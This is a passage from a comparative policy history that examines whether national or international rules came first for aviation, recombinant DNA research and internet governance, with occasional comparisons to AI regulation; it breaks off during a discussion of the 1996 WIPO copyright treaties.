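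The new Canadian regulations required foreign aircraft entering Canada to be registered in their home country, but the United States did not register aircraft. Expecting Congress to act soon, the Air Board exempted American aircraft for six months. Their pilots still had to mark them according to the Convention's scheme and obtain temporary certificates of airworthiness in Canada. Successive Canadian governments renewed the exemption until the two countries concluded an Air Navigation Arrangement in 1929. Throughout the 1920s, American pilots flying to Canada therefore followed parts of a treaty that their own country had not ratified.

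This supports Seyer's mechanism, but it also suggests why the pressure on Congress remained weak. By renewing the exemption, Canada spared American pilots most of the consequences of having no federal law. The episode doesn't show how much of the final American Act came from Canada or Paris.

The Convention even helped settle who could regulate flying within Canada. In 1931 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, ruled that the federal government's exclusive power over aviation was necessary to carry out its treaty obligations. Seyer suggests that a similar power in the US Constitution could have justified federal rules soon after the war if the treaty had gone to the Senate earlier.

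### The treaty in the Senate

The United States signed the Paris Convention on 31 May 1920, one day before the deadline, though some popular accounts say it never signed. The French Foreign Office had at first refused to accept any reservations, but it relented after Secretary of State Bainbridge Colby told his ambassador not to sign without them. Canada signed on similar terms a week later and ratified in 1922.

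The Convention placed ICAN under the direction of the League of Nations, which the United States had declined to join. *Harmonization in the Absence of Official Adherence* (Seyer, 2017) gives this link as the reason the country stayed out of the Convention. Coolidge did not send the treaty to the Senate until 16 June 1926, four weeks after he had signed the Air Commerce Act.

MacCracken's instructions before a session of ICAN in Paris three years later give a different reason for the delay that followed. According to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (MacCracken)* (1929), the Department had recommended on 20 February 1929 that the Senate suspend action because the Commerce Department wanted to try out its own air regulations first. The Senate never approved the treaty, and President Franklin Roosevelt withdrew it in 1933.

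The League explains why the United States didn't ratify the treaty in the early years better than it explains why it still hadn't in 1929. By then the State Department was still willing to consider ratification with amendments and reservations, but American regulations had become a reason to wait. National law first made the treaty less urgent and then became the standard by which American officials judged it. Bouve also reports a suggestion within an American Bar Association committee that the Senate might lack the authority to let ICAN rewrite binding rules. He disagreed, but the objection shows how unusual ICAN's powers looked to American lawyers.

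MacCracken, who had issued the first American regulations, now had instructions to seek changes that would bring the Convention closer to them. He was to press for simpler annexes and support removing the restriction in Article 5. Germany wanted registration to depend on the owner's place of residence instead of nationality. The State Department opposed this because the Air Commerce Act required American ownership. On 15 June 1929 ICAN approved changes to eight articles, including those on registration and on aircraft from non-members, according to the amended edition of *Convention Relating to the Regulation of Aerial Navigation* (1919). Germany's proposals were the reason for the session, so the changes don't reflect American influence alone.

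Although the United States was outside the Convention, its diplomats used it as a reference. In June 1926 the United States and Panama signed a treaty that would require their nationals' aircraft in Panama to follow the Convention's restrictions or others that the two governments agreed. The treaty had still not come into force three years later. The State Department document *The Acting Secretary of State to the French Ambassador (Claudel)* proposed a separate agreement with France, modelled on the draft that Washington was then negotiating with Canada. The agreement would rest on sovereignty over airspace and reciprocal treatment, the same principles as section 6 of the Act. Similar proposals went to Britain, the Irish Free State, Germany, Italy and Spain.

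### From Havana to Chicago

The first general treaty on aviation that the United States ratified was regional. Twenty-one countries in the Americas adopted the *Pan American convention on commercial aviation* (1928) at Havana on 20 February 1928. Dwight Morrow, whose board had prepared the way for the Air Commerce Act, was one of the US delegates. The Senate approved the convention on 20 February 1931, and the United States completed ratification that July.

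The Havana Convention repeats the Paris rule on sovereignty almost word for word. It also follows Paris on innocent passage and closed areas, except that the duty of equal treatment in closed areas covers only aircraft in international commerce.

The Havana Convention left registration, airworthiness and pilots' qualifications to national law instead of setting common rules in annexes. A certificate of airworthiness had to state that the aircraft met the requirements of each country in which it would fly. Pilots had to pass an examination on the traffic rules of every member state they planned to cross. This system protected American regulations from outside revision, but airlines had to deal with many sets of national rules.

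Seventeen years after the Havana meeting, a single worldwide organisation was at work. The United States had invited governments to Chicago in November 1944 to plan civil aviation after the war. The governments could not agree on an international system for allocating airline routes, so they left this largely to agreements between pairs of countries. They agreed to set common technical standards and to create ICAO to maintain them. States that joined the Chicago Convention undertook to leave the Paris and Havana conventions, so the new treaty replaced both.

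The Chicago Convention follows Havana in leaving registration to each state's laws, but its permanent body and technical annexes follow Paris. Article 37 lists eleven subjects on which ICAO should adopt standards, and eight of them correspond to the Paris Convention's eight annexes of 1919, from aircraft markings to customs.

The Air Commerce Act also covers the other three subjects, which are communications and navigation aids, airports, and accidents. It directed the Secretary to establish navigation aids, rate facilities including airports, and investigate accidents. American officials also had long practical experience in some of these fields. By mid-1929 the Aeronautics Branch had standardised a radio beacon that let pilots hear whether they were on course, and the FAA says it remained the standard aid for civil aircraft until after the Second World War.

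A list of subjects is not enough to show that ICAN supplied eight of them and the United States the other three. Those three may have come from elsewhere, since other countries also had airports and radio services by 1944 and ICAN had been extending its annexes for two decades. The eight older subjects may also contain American detail, because an annex on airworthiness can keep its title while every requirement in it changes. Settling the question would require comparing ICAN's last annexes, the American regulations of the time and the Chicago drafts, provision by provision. The framework clearly draws heavily on the Paris Convention, but the American share of the detailed rules is uncertain.

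The Chicago Convention also addressed the old American worry about ICAN's powers. ICAN's amendments had bound every member, but a state that cannot follow an ICAO standard may keep a different rule if it notifies the organisation. This suited the United States, which wanted to keep its own regulations, though it would have suited many other countries too.

### The three tests for the United States

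The results depend on whether an international rule has to include the United States, so the table gives both versions. It leaves out wartime controls and treats the Act as the first federal rule on civil flying.

| Test | American date | Against the first general treaty or body | Against the first one that included the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-rule | Act approved, May 1926 | Paris Convention signed, October 1919: the Act trails by 7 years | American signature, May 1920: the Act trails by 6 years |
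| Binding-law | Act approved, May 1926 | Paris Convention in force, July 1922: the Act trails by 4 years | Arrangement with Canada, 1929: the Act leads by 3 years |
| Working-body | Aeronautics Branch, August 1926 | ICAN, July 1922: the Branch trails by 4 years | Provisional ICAO, June 1945: the Branch leads by 19 years |

For the United States, international action came before national action on every test if rules and bodies that excluded it count. If only those that included it count, the order reverses on the binding-law and working-body tests. National law then leads on the binding-law test by three years if the comparison is with the arrangement with Canada, or five if it is with the Havana Convention.

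The first version is more useful for asking what American legislators could have learned from, and the second for asking whether the country accepted international obligations before it had its own rules, which it did not.

Counting state laws would change the order again, because Connecticut's 1911 aviation law came eight years before the Paris Convention. That law is not a national rule, but a comparison that counted state laws for AI would also have to count them for aviation.

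Canada shows that national rules can take effect first and still draw on international ones. Its full regulations date from December 1919 and the Convention took effect in July 1922, so national law came first on the binding-law test. But Biggar had copied the rules of the air from the Convention and marked the source of nearly every provision.

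## Who made the first rules for recombinant DNA, and when did international law follow?

Scientists proposed the first rules for recombinant DNA before any government asked for them. They began work on national and international rules at the same time, so it is harder than in aviation to tell which came first. Treaties came much later and dealt mostly with a different problem, the trade in modified crops and other living organisms.

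*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes a typical experiment. A researcher uses an enzyme to cut open a small DNA molecule that can copy itself inside a cell, such as a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA) or the DNA of a virus. The researcher then cuts DNA from another organism, joins the two pieces and puts the result into a host cell. As the host multiplies, it copies the foreign DNA too. In the 1970s the usual host was K12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

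In 1972 Paul Berg's team at Stanford joined bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in small laboratory animals. According to biosafety.be's *Biosafety worldwide*, Berg and some colleagues worried that tumour genes could get into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared accidentally creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or made toxins. Many people taking up the technique were biochemists, who had less practice than microbiologists in handling dangerous microbes. All these hazards were conjectures. SV40 itself had contaminated early polio vaccines given to millions of people, and Singer reports no sign that it harmed them.

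### The letter of July 1974

In June 1973, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The academy appointed a committee under Berg, and in July 1974 its eleven members, all at American institutions, published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. They asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. According to Taylor, in *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms*, one was making new plasmids that might spread drug resistance or toxin production, and the other was linking DNA from cancer or animal viruses to DNA that copies itself.

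In the letter, the committee also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early in 1975. NIH created the advisory committee in October 1974, four months before the meeting.

Britain reacted faster. *Nature* printed the letter on 19 July, a week before *Science* did, and on 26 July the British government's research advisers announced a working party. Russell (1984), in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, reports that the Medical Research Council, which funds and runs British laboratories, also sent its laboratory directors confidential letters that month, effectively banning all the experiments Berg's committee had questioned.

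The British ban is the earliest national rule in Russell's account of 32 countries. The council imposed it without a statute, using its authority over its own laboratories, and took its content from an American letter. In France, the national research centre awarded the biologist Philippe Kourilsky a grant but advised him orally not to use it for genetic manipulation.

### How international was Asilomar?

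About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, including 52 scientists from 15 other countries. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records their main conclusion that most work on recombinant DNA could proceed if the safeguards matched the estimated risk.

The participants sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk. Minimal-risk work needed only the ordinary practices of a clinical laboratory, such as wearing a laboratory coat and not eating at the bench. High-risk work needed air locks, treatment of exhaust air and waste, and a shower before leaving. Researchers were also to use bacteria and plasmids that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed that some experiments should wait, including work with DNA from highly dangerous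 pathogens and with toxin genes.

France and West Germany both used Asilomar's recommendations until they had something more detailed. But the American academy organised the conference, American agencies paid for it, four of the five organisers worked in the United States, and a committee of the academy approved the final statement. Berg was reluctant to invite Martin Kaplan of the World Health Organization (WHO) because he thought the WHO too bureaucratic, and Kaplan was not invited. No government negotiated or signed the statement, unlike the declarations of the later AI summits.

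The Asilomar organisers asked scientists to use their proposals until national codes of practice were ready. They noted that national bodies in many countries were already preparing these codes, and cited as examples the new NIH committee and a British report published a month before the conference.

### How the NIH Guidelines worked

The NIH committee, later called the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, first met immediately after Asilomar and adopted the conference's recommendations as a stopgap. It then produced three competing drafts. In December 1975 members compared them line by line and voted on each item. Fredrickson, the NIH director, calls this "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure" in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. He held a public hearing, added some administrative rules and issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976. According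 to NIH (1976), the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions than the Guidelines did.

The Guidelines combined biological containment with four levels of physical containment. P1 was standard good practice, P2 and P3 added special equipment and procedures, and P4 required an isolated facility of the kind built for the most dangerous microbes.

Biological containment meant choosing hosts and plasmids or viruses that would die or fail to spread if they escaped, and it had three levels. The ordinary K12 strain and its usual plasmids counted as EK1. EK2 required laboratory tests showing that a marker gene would survive outside special laboratory conditions at a rate of no more than one in 100 million. EK3 systems also had to pass tests in animals.

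Each experiment needed a combination of the two. Singer gives the requirements for putting a mixture of all an organism's DNA fragments into K12:

| Source of the foreign DNA | Physical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | P3 or P4 | EK3 with P3, EK2 with P4 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

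A researcher who first purified a single harmless DNA fragment could lower either the physical or the biological containment by one level. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system by January 1977, so work with primate DNA was possible only in the few P4 laboratories. The Guidelines prohibited six kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA.

The lead researcher had to estimate the hazard and choose the containment. A biohazard committee at the university or institute certified the facilities, and NIH's scientific reviewers checked the researcher's estimate when they considered the grant application. Disagreements they could not settle with the researcher went to the advisory committee or to a new NIH office for recombinant DNA.

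### Why Congress passed no statute

The Guidelines applied to NIH's own laboratories and to everyone with an NIH grant or contract. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department and two other agencies had extended them to their own grantees. Companies spending their own money could ignore them, though most industries decided to comply, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982). Fredrickson stresses that these were guidelines and not regulations. A laboratory that broke them risked its funding, but they were not legally binding.

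On 7 February 1977, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, voted 9–0 to make the NIH Guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city. The *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* also added some local rules and banned any experiment that required stricter containment than P3 and EK2. Laboratories that broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. Cambridge Day describes it as the country's first local ordinance on genetic experimentation. It does not count in the three tests because it was a city rule, like the 1784 balloon order in Paris.

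Members of Congress tried to do the same for the whole country, introducing twelve bills in 1977 and 1978. A committee of federal agencies agreed that only a statute could extend the Guidelines to all research. Two bills got through congressional committee, but neither reached the floor of the House or the Senate.

Fredrickson mainly credits scientists' lobbying for stopping the legislation. NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed laws, including those setting heavy penalties, and scientists and their organisations then appealed to Congress. Supporters of a statute also disagreed about whether it should stop cities and states from setting stricter rules. UNIDO's *An International Approach to Biotechnology Safety* offers a simpler explanation, that the Guidelines were already fairly restrictive and adopting them prevented legislation.

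Both explanations are plausible, and both became stronger as scientists lowered their estimates of the risk. NIH relaxed the Guidelines from January 1979, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K12, the host in about 80 percent of studies. A much weaker bill also failed in 1980, though it would only have required people not covered by the Guidelines to report their work. UNIDO's study found no evidence of harm from the technique, though this does not prove that the early rules were unnecessary.

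The United States passed no special statute in this period. In June 1986 the White House published a Coordinated Framework that divided oversight of biotechnology among agencies under existing laws, according to the National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology*.

### Britain's reports and regulations

In 1973 a technician caught smallpox after watching an experiment at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Two people who visited the patient in the next bed also caught it, and both died. Because of these infections, an official British group was already studying dangerous microbes when Berg's letter appeared.

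Lord Ashby's working party on recombinant DNA finished in five months, and its report went to Parliament in January 1975. The report recommended that work continue, with a central advisory service, a safety officer in each laboratory and precautions like those for known pathogens. Russell criticises it for relying on routine precautions when nobody knew what the hazards were.

A second working party, under Sir Robert Williams, published a code of practice in 1976. The code set four levels of physical containment but banned nothing outright and assigned few experiments to a level in advance. A central committee, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), would judge each proposal and build up a kind of case law. Fredrickson describes the American rules as a code and the British ones as common law.

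GMAG's membership was also unusual, with only eight scientific and medical experts among its 19 members. Four others came from trade unions, four represented the public, two represented management, and one was the chairman. The group first met at the end of 1976 and initially relied on voluntary cooperation. It had received 102 proposals from 27 centres by mid-February 1978.

Turning this into law took longer, partly because officials struggled to define genetic manipulation. Their first draft covered any activity likely to alter an organism's genetic constitution, which Russell notes could have included making yoghurt and having children. The final regulations took effect on 1 August 1978 and required anyone planning genetic manipulation, including companies, to notify both GMAG and the Health and Safety Executive, the government's workplace safety inspectorate.

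The regulations covered only notification, so they did not compel anyone to take GMAG's advice. When a member of parliament asked why they were so limited, the minister John Grant answered that the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 already protected workers and the public, according to Hansard (1978). Inspectors could use GMAG's guidance to judge whether a laboratory was complying with the Act. Britain therefore got binding rules without a new statute, while the American attempt needed Congress to pass one.

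Taylor, who worked for the Health and Safety Executive, says that Britain had about ten years' experience with such a system before any other European Community member had a law on genetic modification. Eight years is more accurate, because Denmark passed a gene technology statute in 1986.

### How other countries copied the two models

Nearly all of the thirty other countries in Russell's survey had written their own guidelines or borrowed another country's by 1979 or 1980. Brazil, Mexico, Norway, Poland and Switzerland used the American Guidelines, and Denmark used the British code. Australia took its rules for physical containment from Britain and those for biological containment from the United States. Canada was more independent, circulating a draft before NIH had finished its own. The Canadian guidelines had six levels of physical containment and three of biological containment.

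Most countries enforced their guidelines through research funding, so the guidelines often did not cover companies. The Soviet Union and Hungary made theirs legally enforceable. The Soviet text drew on both models, and the Hungarian one followed the American model. Russell does not say when these rules took effect, so the British regulations of 1978 are the earliest binding national rules with a firm date.

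Many governments had preferred to wait for the American and British assessments because they themselves knew little about the risks. NIH also promoted its Guidelines abroad. On the day it issued them, it announced that William Gartland, the head of its new recombinant DNA office, was leaving for Geneva to brief the WHO and other organisations. It also sent the Guidelines to the science attachés of foreign embassies in Washington. The two countries' rules thus spread without a treaty, whereas Canada had taken its aviation rules from an international text.

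### What the WHO and European bodies did

International scientific bodies mostly compared and passed on these national rules. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of scientists from seventeen states, paid for five scientists to attend Asilomar. Its standing committee on recombinant DNA first met in February 1976 and later advised countries not to combine parts of the American and British systems. It also ran training courses and sponsored an experiment to test whether recombinant bacteria could infect mice with a virus.

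In October 1976 the European Science Foundation, made up of research councils and academies from eighteen states, recommended the British code to all its members. The Foundation preferred this code because it relied more on physical containment, which had already been tried, and because it covered all laboratories. Most national advisory committees belonged to research councils that were members of the Foundation, so its advice went directly to the people who applied the rules. In 1980 its liaison committee concluded that similar precautions were in place or planned in every country represented.

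The WHO had less influence. In June 1975 its medical research advisers argued that it should weigh the risks and benefits of recombinant DNA as it would for any other microbiological research, but they set no rules for laboratories. The WHO later worked on safe transport, emergency plans and general laboratory safety, but Russell finds that it did not greatly affect the control measures. Other United Nations agencies did even less. An official at the British education department told Russell they were relieved that UNESCO was not much involved, because universal membership makes agreement difficult.

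In December 1978 the European Commission proposed a binding directive that would have made member states require advance notice of all recombinant DNA work and advance approval of all but low-risk work. British trade unions welcomed the idea, but British industry called it out of date, and the British, French and Danish governments objected. By then most scientists thought the risks were smaller than they had believed in 1974. The Commission withdrew the proposal and settled for recommending that countries register the work. The Council adopted this non-binding recommendation in 1982.

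### From the OECD to the Cartagena Protocol

International rules became more important when companies began to grow modified microbes in large tanks and researchers wanted to test modified plants outdoors. The OECD started work on biotechnology safety in 1983. In 1986 experts from its 24 member countries, under a chairman from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, published *Recombinant DNA Safety Considerations*. They concluded that a company needed no containment beyond what production required if its host organism could not survive outside the fermenter or compete in the environment.

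The European Community adopted two directives in 1990. One covered contained use, meaning work with modified microbes in laboratories and factories. The other covered deliberate release and the sale of products containing modified organisms. A national authority could decide on its own whether to allow a field trial, but it had to consult all the other member states before allowing a product onto the market.

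Governments opened the Convention on Biological Diversity for signature at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, and it took effect in December 1993. Most of it concerns the conservation and use of nature. Article 8 requires members to have some means of controlling the environmental risks of modified organisms, and Article 19 requires them to consider a separate protocol on the subject.

That became the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in Montreal in January 2000 and which took effect in September 2003. It governs living modified organisms, such as seeds and live fish, but not products like flour or oil made from them. Before the first shipment of an organism intended for release into the environment, the exporter or the exporting country must notify the importing country. The importing country then has the risks assessed and decides whether to accept the organism. It may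 refuse even if the science is uncertain.

| Instrument | Adopted | Gap from the NIH Guidelines of 1976 | In force | Gap from 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD safety considerations | 1986 | 10 years | Not binding | – |
| European directives | 1990 | 14 years | National laws due by 1991 | 15 years |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | 1992 | 16 years | 1993 | 17 years |
| Cartagena Protocol | 2000 | 24 years | 2003 | 27 years |

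### The trade dispute

Negotiators had meant to finish the Protocol in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, but the talks failed. The United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, which called themselves the Miami Group, exported large amounts of grain or seed and feared that importing countries would use safety as an excuse to keep out their crops. They wanted trade rules to take priority. Most developing countries wanted the Protocol to cover bulk grain as well as seeds. The European Community, which had stopped approving new modified crops in 1998, wanted to let countries act on precaution.

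The Montreal text was a compromise. Countries kept the right to refuse imports when the scientific evidence was uncertain, but genetically modified grain for food, animal feed or processing was exempt from the advance notification procedure. Instead, a country that approves such a crop at home has to post the decision on a shared website, and importing countries can apply their own laws. The preamble leaves unsettled whether the Protocol takes priority over other agreements, since it says both that the Protocol does not change countries' existing obligations and that it is not subordinate to other agreements.

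In May 2003, four months before the Protocol took effect, the United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization, complaining about delays in European approvals. In 2006 a panel ruled that the delays had broken trade rules. It decided that it did not have to take the Protocol into account, since none of the three complainants had joined the Protocol.

The United States cannot join the Cartagena Protocol unless it first joins the Convention on Biological Diversity. It signed the Convention in 1993, but the Senate has never approved it. American exporters still have to meet the import rules of countries that have joined the Protocol, much as American pilots in the 1920s had to follow parts of the Paris Convention when they flew to Canada.

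### Is Cartagena the right comparison?

The 27-year gap between the NIH Guidelines and the Protocol is weaker evidence than it looks that national rules come decades earlier, because the two have different subjects. The Guidelines set rules for keeping organisms inside a laboratory, including containment levels such as P3 and EK2, which have no equivalent in the Protocol. The Protocol deals mainly with organisms intended for export, and its notification procedure exempts those intended for contained use.

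The closest international counterparts to the Guidelines are the Asilomar statement and the European Science Foundation's recommendation, both issued within two years of 1976. No worldwide treaty on laboratory safety followed, so if only a treaty counts, the Guidelines still have no international counterpart.

The Protocol is better compared with national rules on releases. NIH prohibited releases in 1976, but only for the researchers it funded. Denmark controlled them by statute from 1986, and Britain required notice of them by law from 1989. Measured from these two laws, national rules came 17 and 14 years before the Protocol took effect, rather than 27. It would also have been difficult to write detailed rules on trade in modified seeds in 1976, because none were on sale yet.

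International rules came early on two other subjects, weapons and patents. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 took effect in 1975, a year before the NIH Guidelines. In 1982 the NIH advisory committee decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons, because it considered the Convention broad enough. The first international agreement on balloons also dealt with military use. In 1977, while Congress was still debating laboratory safety, governments meeting in Budapest agreed on a treaty that let inventors deposit a microbe in one country for patent applications in several.

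### The three tests for recombinant DNA

For laboratory and industrial safety, the results depend on whether Asilomar is classified as an international event or an American professional one. If a conference of scientists counts as international, EMBO's committee should too. The last column treats Asilomar as American and includes only what governments agreed or set up together. European Community law is treated as national, as elsewhere in this comparison.

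| Test | First national date | Counting Asilomar and other scientific bodies | Counting only governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-rule | British research council's ban, July 1974 | Asilomar, February 1975: national rules lead by 1 year | OECD, 1986: national rules lead by 12 years |
| Binding-law | British regulations, August 1978 | Biodiversity convention in force, December 1993: national rules lead by 15 years | The same |
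| Working-body | NIH advisory committee, February 1975 | EMBO committee, February 1976: the national body leads by 1 year | OECD safety programme, 1983: the national body leads by 8 years |

National rules come first in every row, but their one-year lead on the any-rule test depends on counting the British ban, which was a research council's instruction to its own laboratories. If the ban doesn't count as a national rule, the first one is the NIH Guidelines, which came a year after Asilomar, and the order on that test reverses.

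The binding-law result is more secure. Counting the European directives as international law would shorten the national lead from 15 years to 12, and dating international law from the Cartagena Protocol would lengthen it to 25. In the working-body test, none of the three bodies had its own legal powers, and even under the Protocol, national authorities make the decisions.

National and international work influenced each other. The British ban followed the American letter, and NIH turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed rules, which other countries then copied. By the late 1980s international work was shaping national law. When Britain replaced its regulations in 1989, it adopted the OECD's lighter treatment of low-risk industrial production, and the definitions in the new regulations were very similar to those in the two draft European directives.

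## Which internet rules began at home and which abroad?

The internet never had one general law or treaty like the Air Commerce Act or the Paris Convention. It has had several governance models, although Vermeer refers to only one in suggesting that a similar model may suit AI that poses minimal risks. Governments made rules on names and addresses, users' posts, copyright, computer crime and personal data at different times, and whether national or international rules came first depends on the subject.

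Two of the five sets of rules, those on personal data and computer crime, are older than the public internet. Legislators wrote the first of these laws with mainframe computers in mind, and courts and regulators later applied such laws online.

### Names and addresses

Computers on the internet find each other by numerical addresses, and the domain name system lets people use names such as example.org instead. The root, at the top of the system, lists all the endings in use, including general ones like .com and national ones like .fr. Whoever controls the root decides which endings exist. *Management of Internet Domain Names and Addresses* (2000), a report by the head of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), compares deleting a country's ending to disconnecting the country.

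The US government's control began with contracts. Jon Postel and other researchers at the University of Southern California kept the lists of names and numbers with Defense Department money, and their work became known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). In 1993 the National Science Foundation, a US agency that funds research, made an agreement for Network Solutions, a Virginia company, to register names ending in .com, .net and .org. In 1995 the foundation let the company charge $50 a year for each name.

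Many people disliked this monopoly. In 1996 IANA, the ITU, a committee of US agencies, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and several other bodies set up an international committee to reform the system. Its plan became the 1997 memorandum on top-level domains, under which companies around the world would compete to sell names and enter them in shared databases run by a neutral operator. A new procedure would settle disputes with trademark owners. According to ICANNWiki's *gTLD-MoU*, the memorandum would have moved management from the US government to a self-regulatory organisation with public and private members.

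The ITU agreed to hold the signatures to the memorandum and hosted a signing meeting in Geneva from 29 April to 1 May 1997. Before the meeting, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright complained that the ITU's staff lacked authority from member governments to hold it. The memorandum was a soft instrument, open to companies and associations as well as governments. The ITU's secretary-general called this approach "voluntary multilateralism" (Tarjanne 1997, *Internet Governance*).

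President Clinton responded on 1 July 1997 by directing the US Commerce Department to privatise the domain name system, according to NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998). In its Green Paper of January 1998, the department first proposed to license five new top-level registries itself. It dropped this idea after receiving more than 650 comments. Its White Paper of June 1998, a non-binding statement of policy, instead set out principles for handing the system to a new non-profit corporation, which had to be incorporated in the United States.

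The new corporation was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which was founded in California in the autumn of 1998 and signed an agreement with the Commerce Department that November. The White Paper had ruled out official government representatives on the board, so governments could only advise, through a committee. Between 25 and 30 governments and international organisations were active in the committee by 2000.

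Although the Americans had rejected the memorandum, two of its main ideas survived. In 1997 Network Solutions had called shared registration "unworkable", but in 1999 competing companies began registering .com names in one central database. ICANN's procedure for trademark disputes, which started that December, was a later version of the one the international committee had designed with WIPO.

In November 1999, Congress passed a law against registering other people's trademarks as domain names in bad faith. The Clinton administration opposed the law because it wanted ICANN to handle these disputes. If the registrant was beyond the reach of American courts, a trademark owner could sue over the name itself, because the .com registry was in the United States. American law could therefore determine who kept a .com name, even when the registrant was abroad.

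Other governments challenged this arrangement at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Several wanted an intergovernmental body to take over, but the United States refused to give up its role. The compromise at Tunis left ICANN in place and created the Internet Governance Forum, which first met in 2006 and can discuss policy but not decide it. In 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its remaining oversight, on condition that no intergovernmental organisation replaced it. Its contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016, 16 years after the White Paper's deadline for withdrawal, though ICANN is still a Californian corporation.

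The UN reviewed the summit's results in December 2025. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, governments made the forum permanent, with a secretariat inside the UN, but gave it no power to make rules. One dispute late in the talks was over whether to give governments their own segment of the forum. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) explains that they settled on a dialogue among governments in which everyone else can take part, but did not decide how it will work.

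Whether the American or the international rule for names and addresses came first depends on whether a contract counts as a rule. If it does, the American rule came first, because the 1993 agreement was made four years before the memorandum. Otherwise, the memorandum came first, a year before the White Paper, which would then be the first American rule.

### Who is liable for what users post?

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, was legally the publisher of a user's allegedly defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. The ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. In February 1996 Congress responded with section 230, part of the Communications Decency Act. Under it, no one may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and a service may remove material in good faith without becoming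 liable for doing so. These protections do not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property law. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the Act's main restrictions on indecent material but left section 230 in place.

Other countries acted at almost the same time and chose different rules. In February 1996 China's government ordered all international internet traffic through channels it had approved and banned the spread of obscene material. From July, Singapore's broadcasting regulator licensed internet providers and could make them block sites. Britain's Defamation Act, also passed that July, gave services a defence if they had taken reasonable care and did not know they were helping to publish a defamatory statement. Under a German law of 1997, a company storing someone else's content was responsible for it only if it knew of the content and could reasonably block it. The European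 Union adopted a similar rule in 2000.

No general treaty on liability followed. In 2003 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, issued a non-binding declaration that states should not make services monitor everything their users post. Treaties on computer crime require states to punish people who post certain material, such as images of child abuse, but do not specify when the company carrying it is liable.

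The first binding international rules came in trade agreements. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since July 2020, limits when a member can treat an online service as the creator of its users' content. The wording closely follows section 230, so this international rule came from an American statute enacted 24 years earlier. In 2019 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi tried to have the clause removed because Congress was considering changes to section 230. According to CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, Democrats wanted to narrow section 230's immunity so that platforms would moderate more, while Republicans suspected platforms of bias against conservatives.

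In the UN's 2025 review, governments reaffirmed freedom of expression, called for an end to internet shutdowns and promised to cooperate against disinformation and hate speech, but said nothing precise about liability.

### How a stalled copyright bill became a treaty duty

Copyright is the clearest example of an international rule coming before the American one, though the international rule started as an American proposal.

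In 1989 WIPO began work in Geneva to update the Berne Convention, the principal copyright treaty, which governments had last revised in 1971. According to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *WIPO Copyright Treaty (WCT) (1996) and WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty (WPPT)* (1998), one aim was to state explicitly that copyright covered computer programs and databases. In 1992 WIPO split off a second treaty, for performers and record producers. Jaszi's *Summary of International Copyright and IP Activities* (2001), written in mid-1996, reports that copyright on the internet was not on the agenda for most of this period.

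Meanwhile, an American working group under Bruce Lehman, the commissioner of patents and trademarks, was studying online copyright. It held hearings from late 1993, published a draft in 1994 and released its final White Paper simultaneously in Washington and Geneva in September 1995. Jaszi took this as a sign that the proposals were meant for the whole world.

Bills containing the proposals reached both houses of Congress that month. They would have done three main things:

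- given copyright owners a right to control digital transmission of their works
- banned devices and services for getting around copy protection
- punished people who falsified the information attached to a work about its owner and terms of use.

Film studios, record companies and publishers supported the bills. Libraries, teachers, computer manufacturers and telephone companies wanted major changes. The bills did not say whether an internet provider was liable for its customers' infringements or how exceptions such as fair use would work online. Hearings and negotiations did not produce an agreement.

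In November 1995, while Congress was still considering the bills, the American delegation submitted matching proposals in Geneva. Jaszi thought the proposed ban on circumventing copy protection was arguably stricter than the one in the bills. In May 1996, WIPO's members agreed, with American support, to hold a treaty conference that December. By May, Congress was very unlikely to act before 1997.

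In June 1996 an interviewer asked Lehman what the administration would do if the bill failed. He said it would go to Geneva and try to negotiate treaties, which might then need implementing legislation, giving the administration "a sort of second bite of the apple". Lehman was responsible for the proposal both at home and abroad, since he had written most of the White Paper and led the delegation to WIPO.

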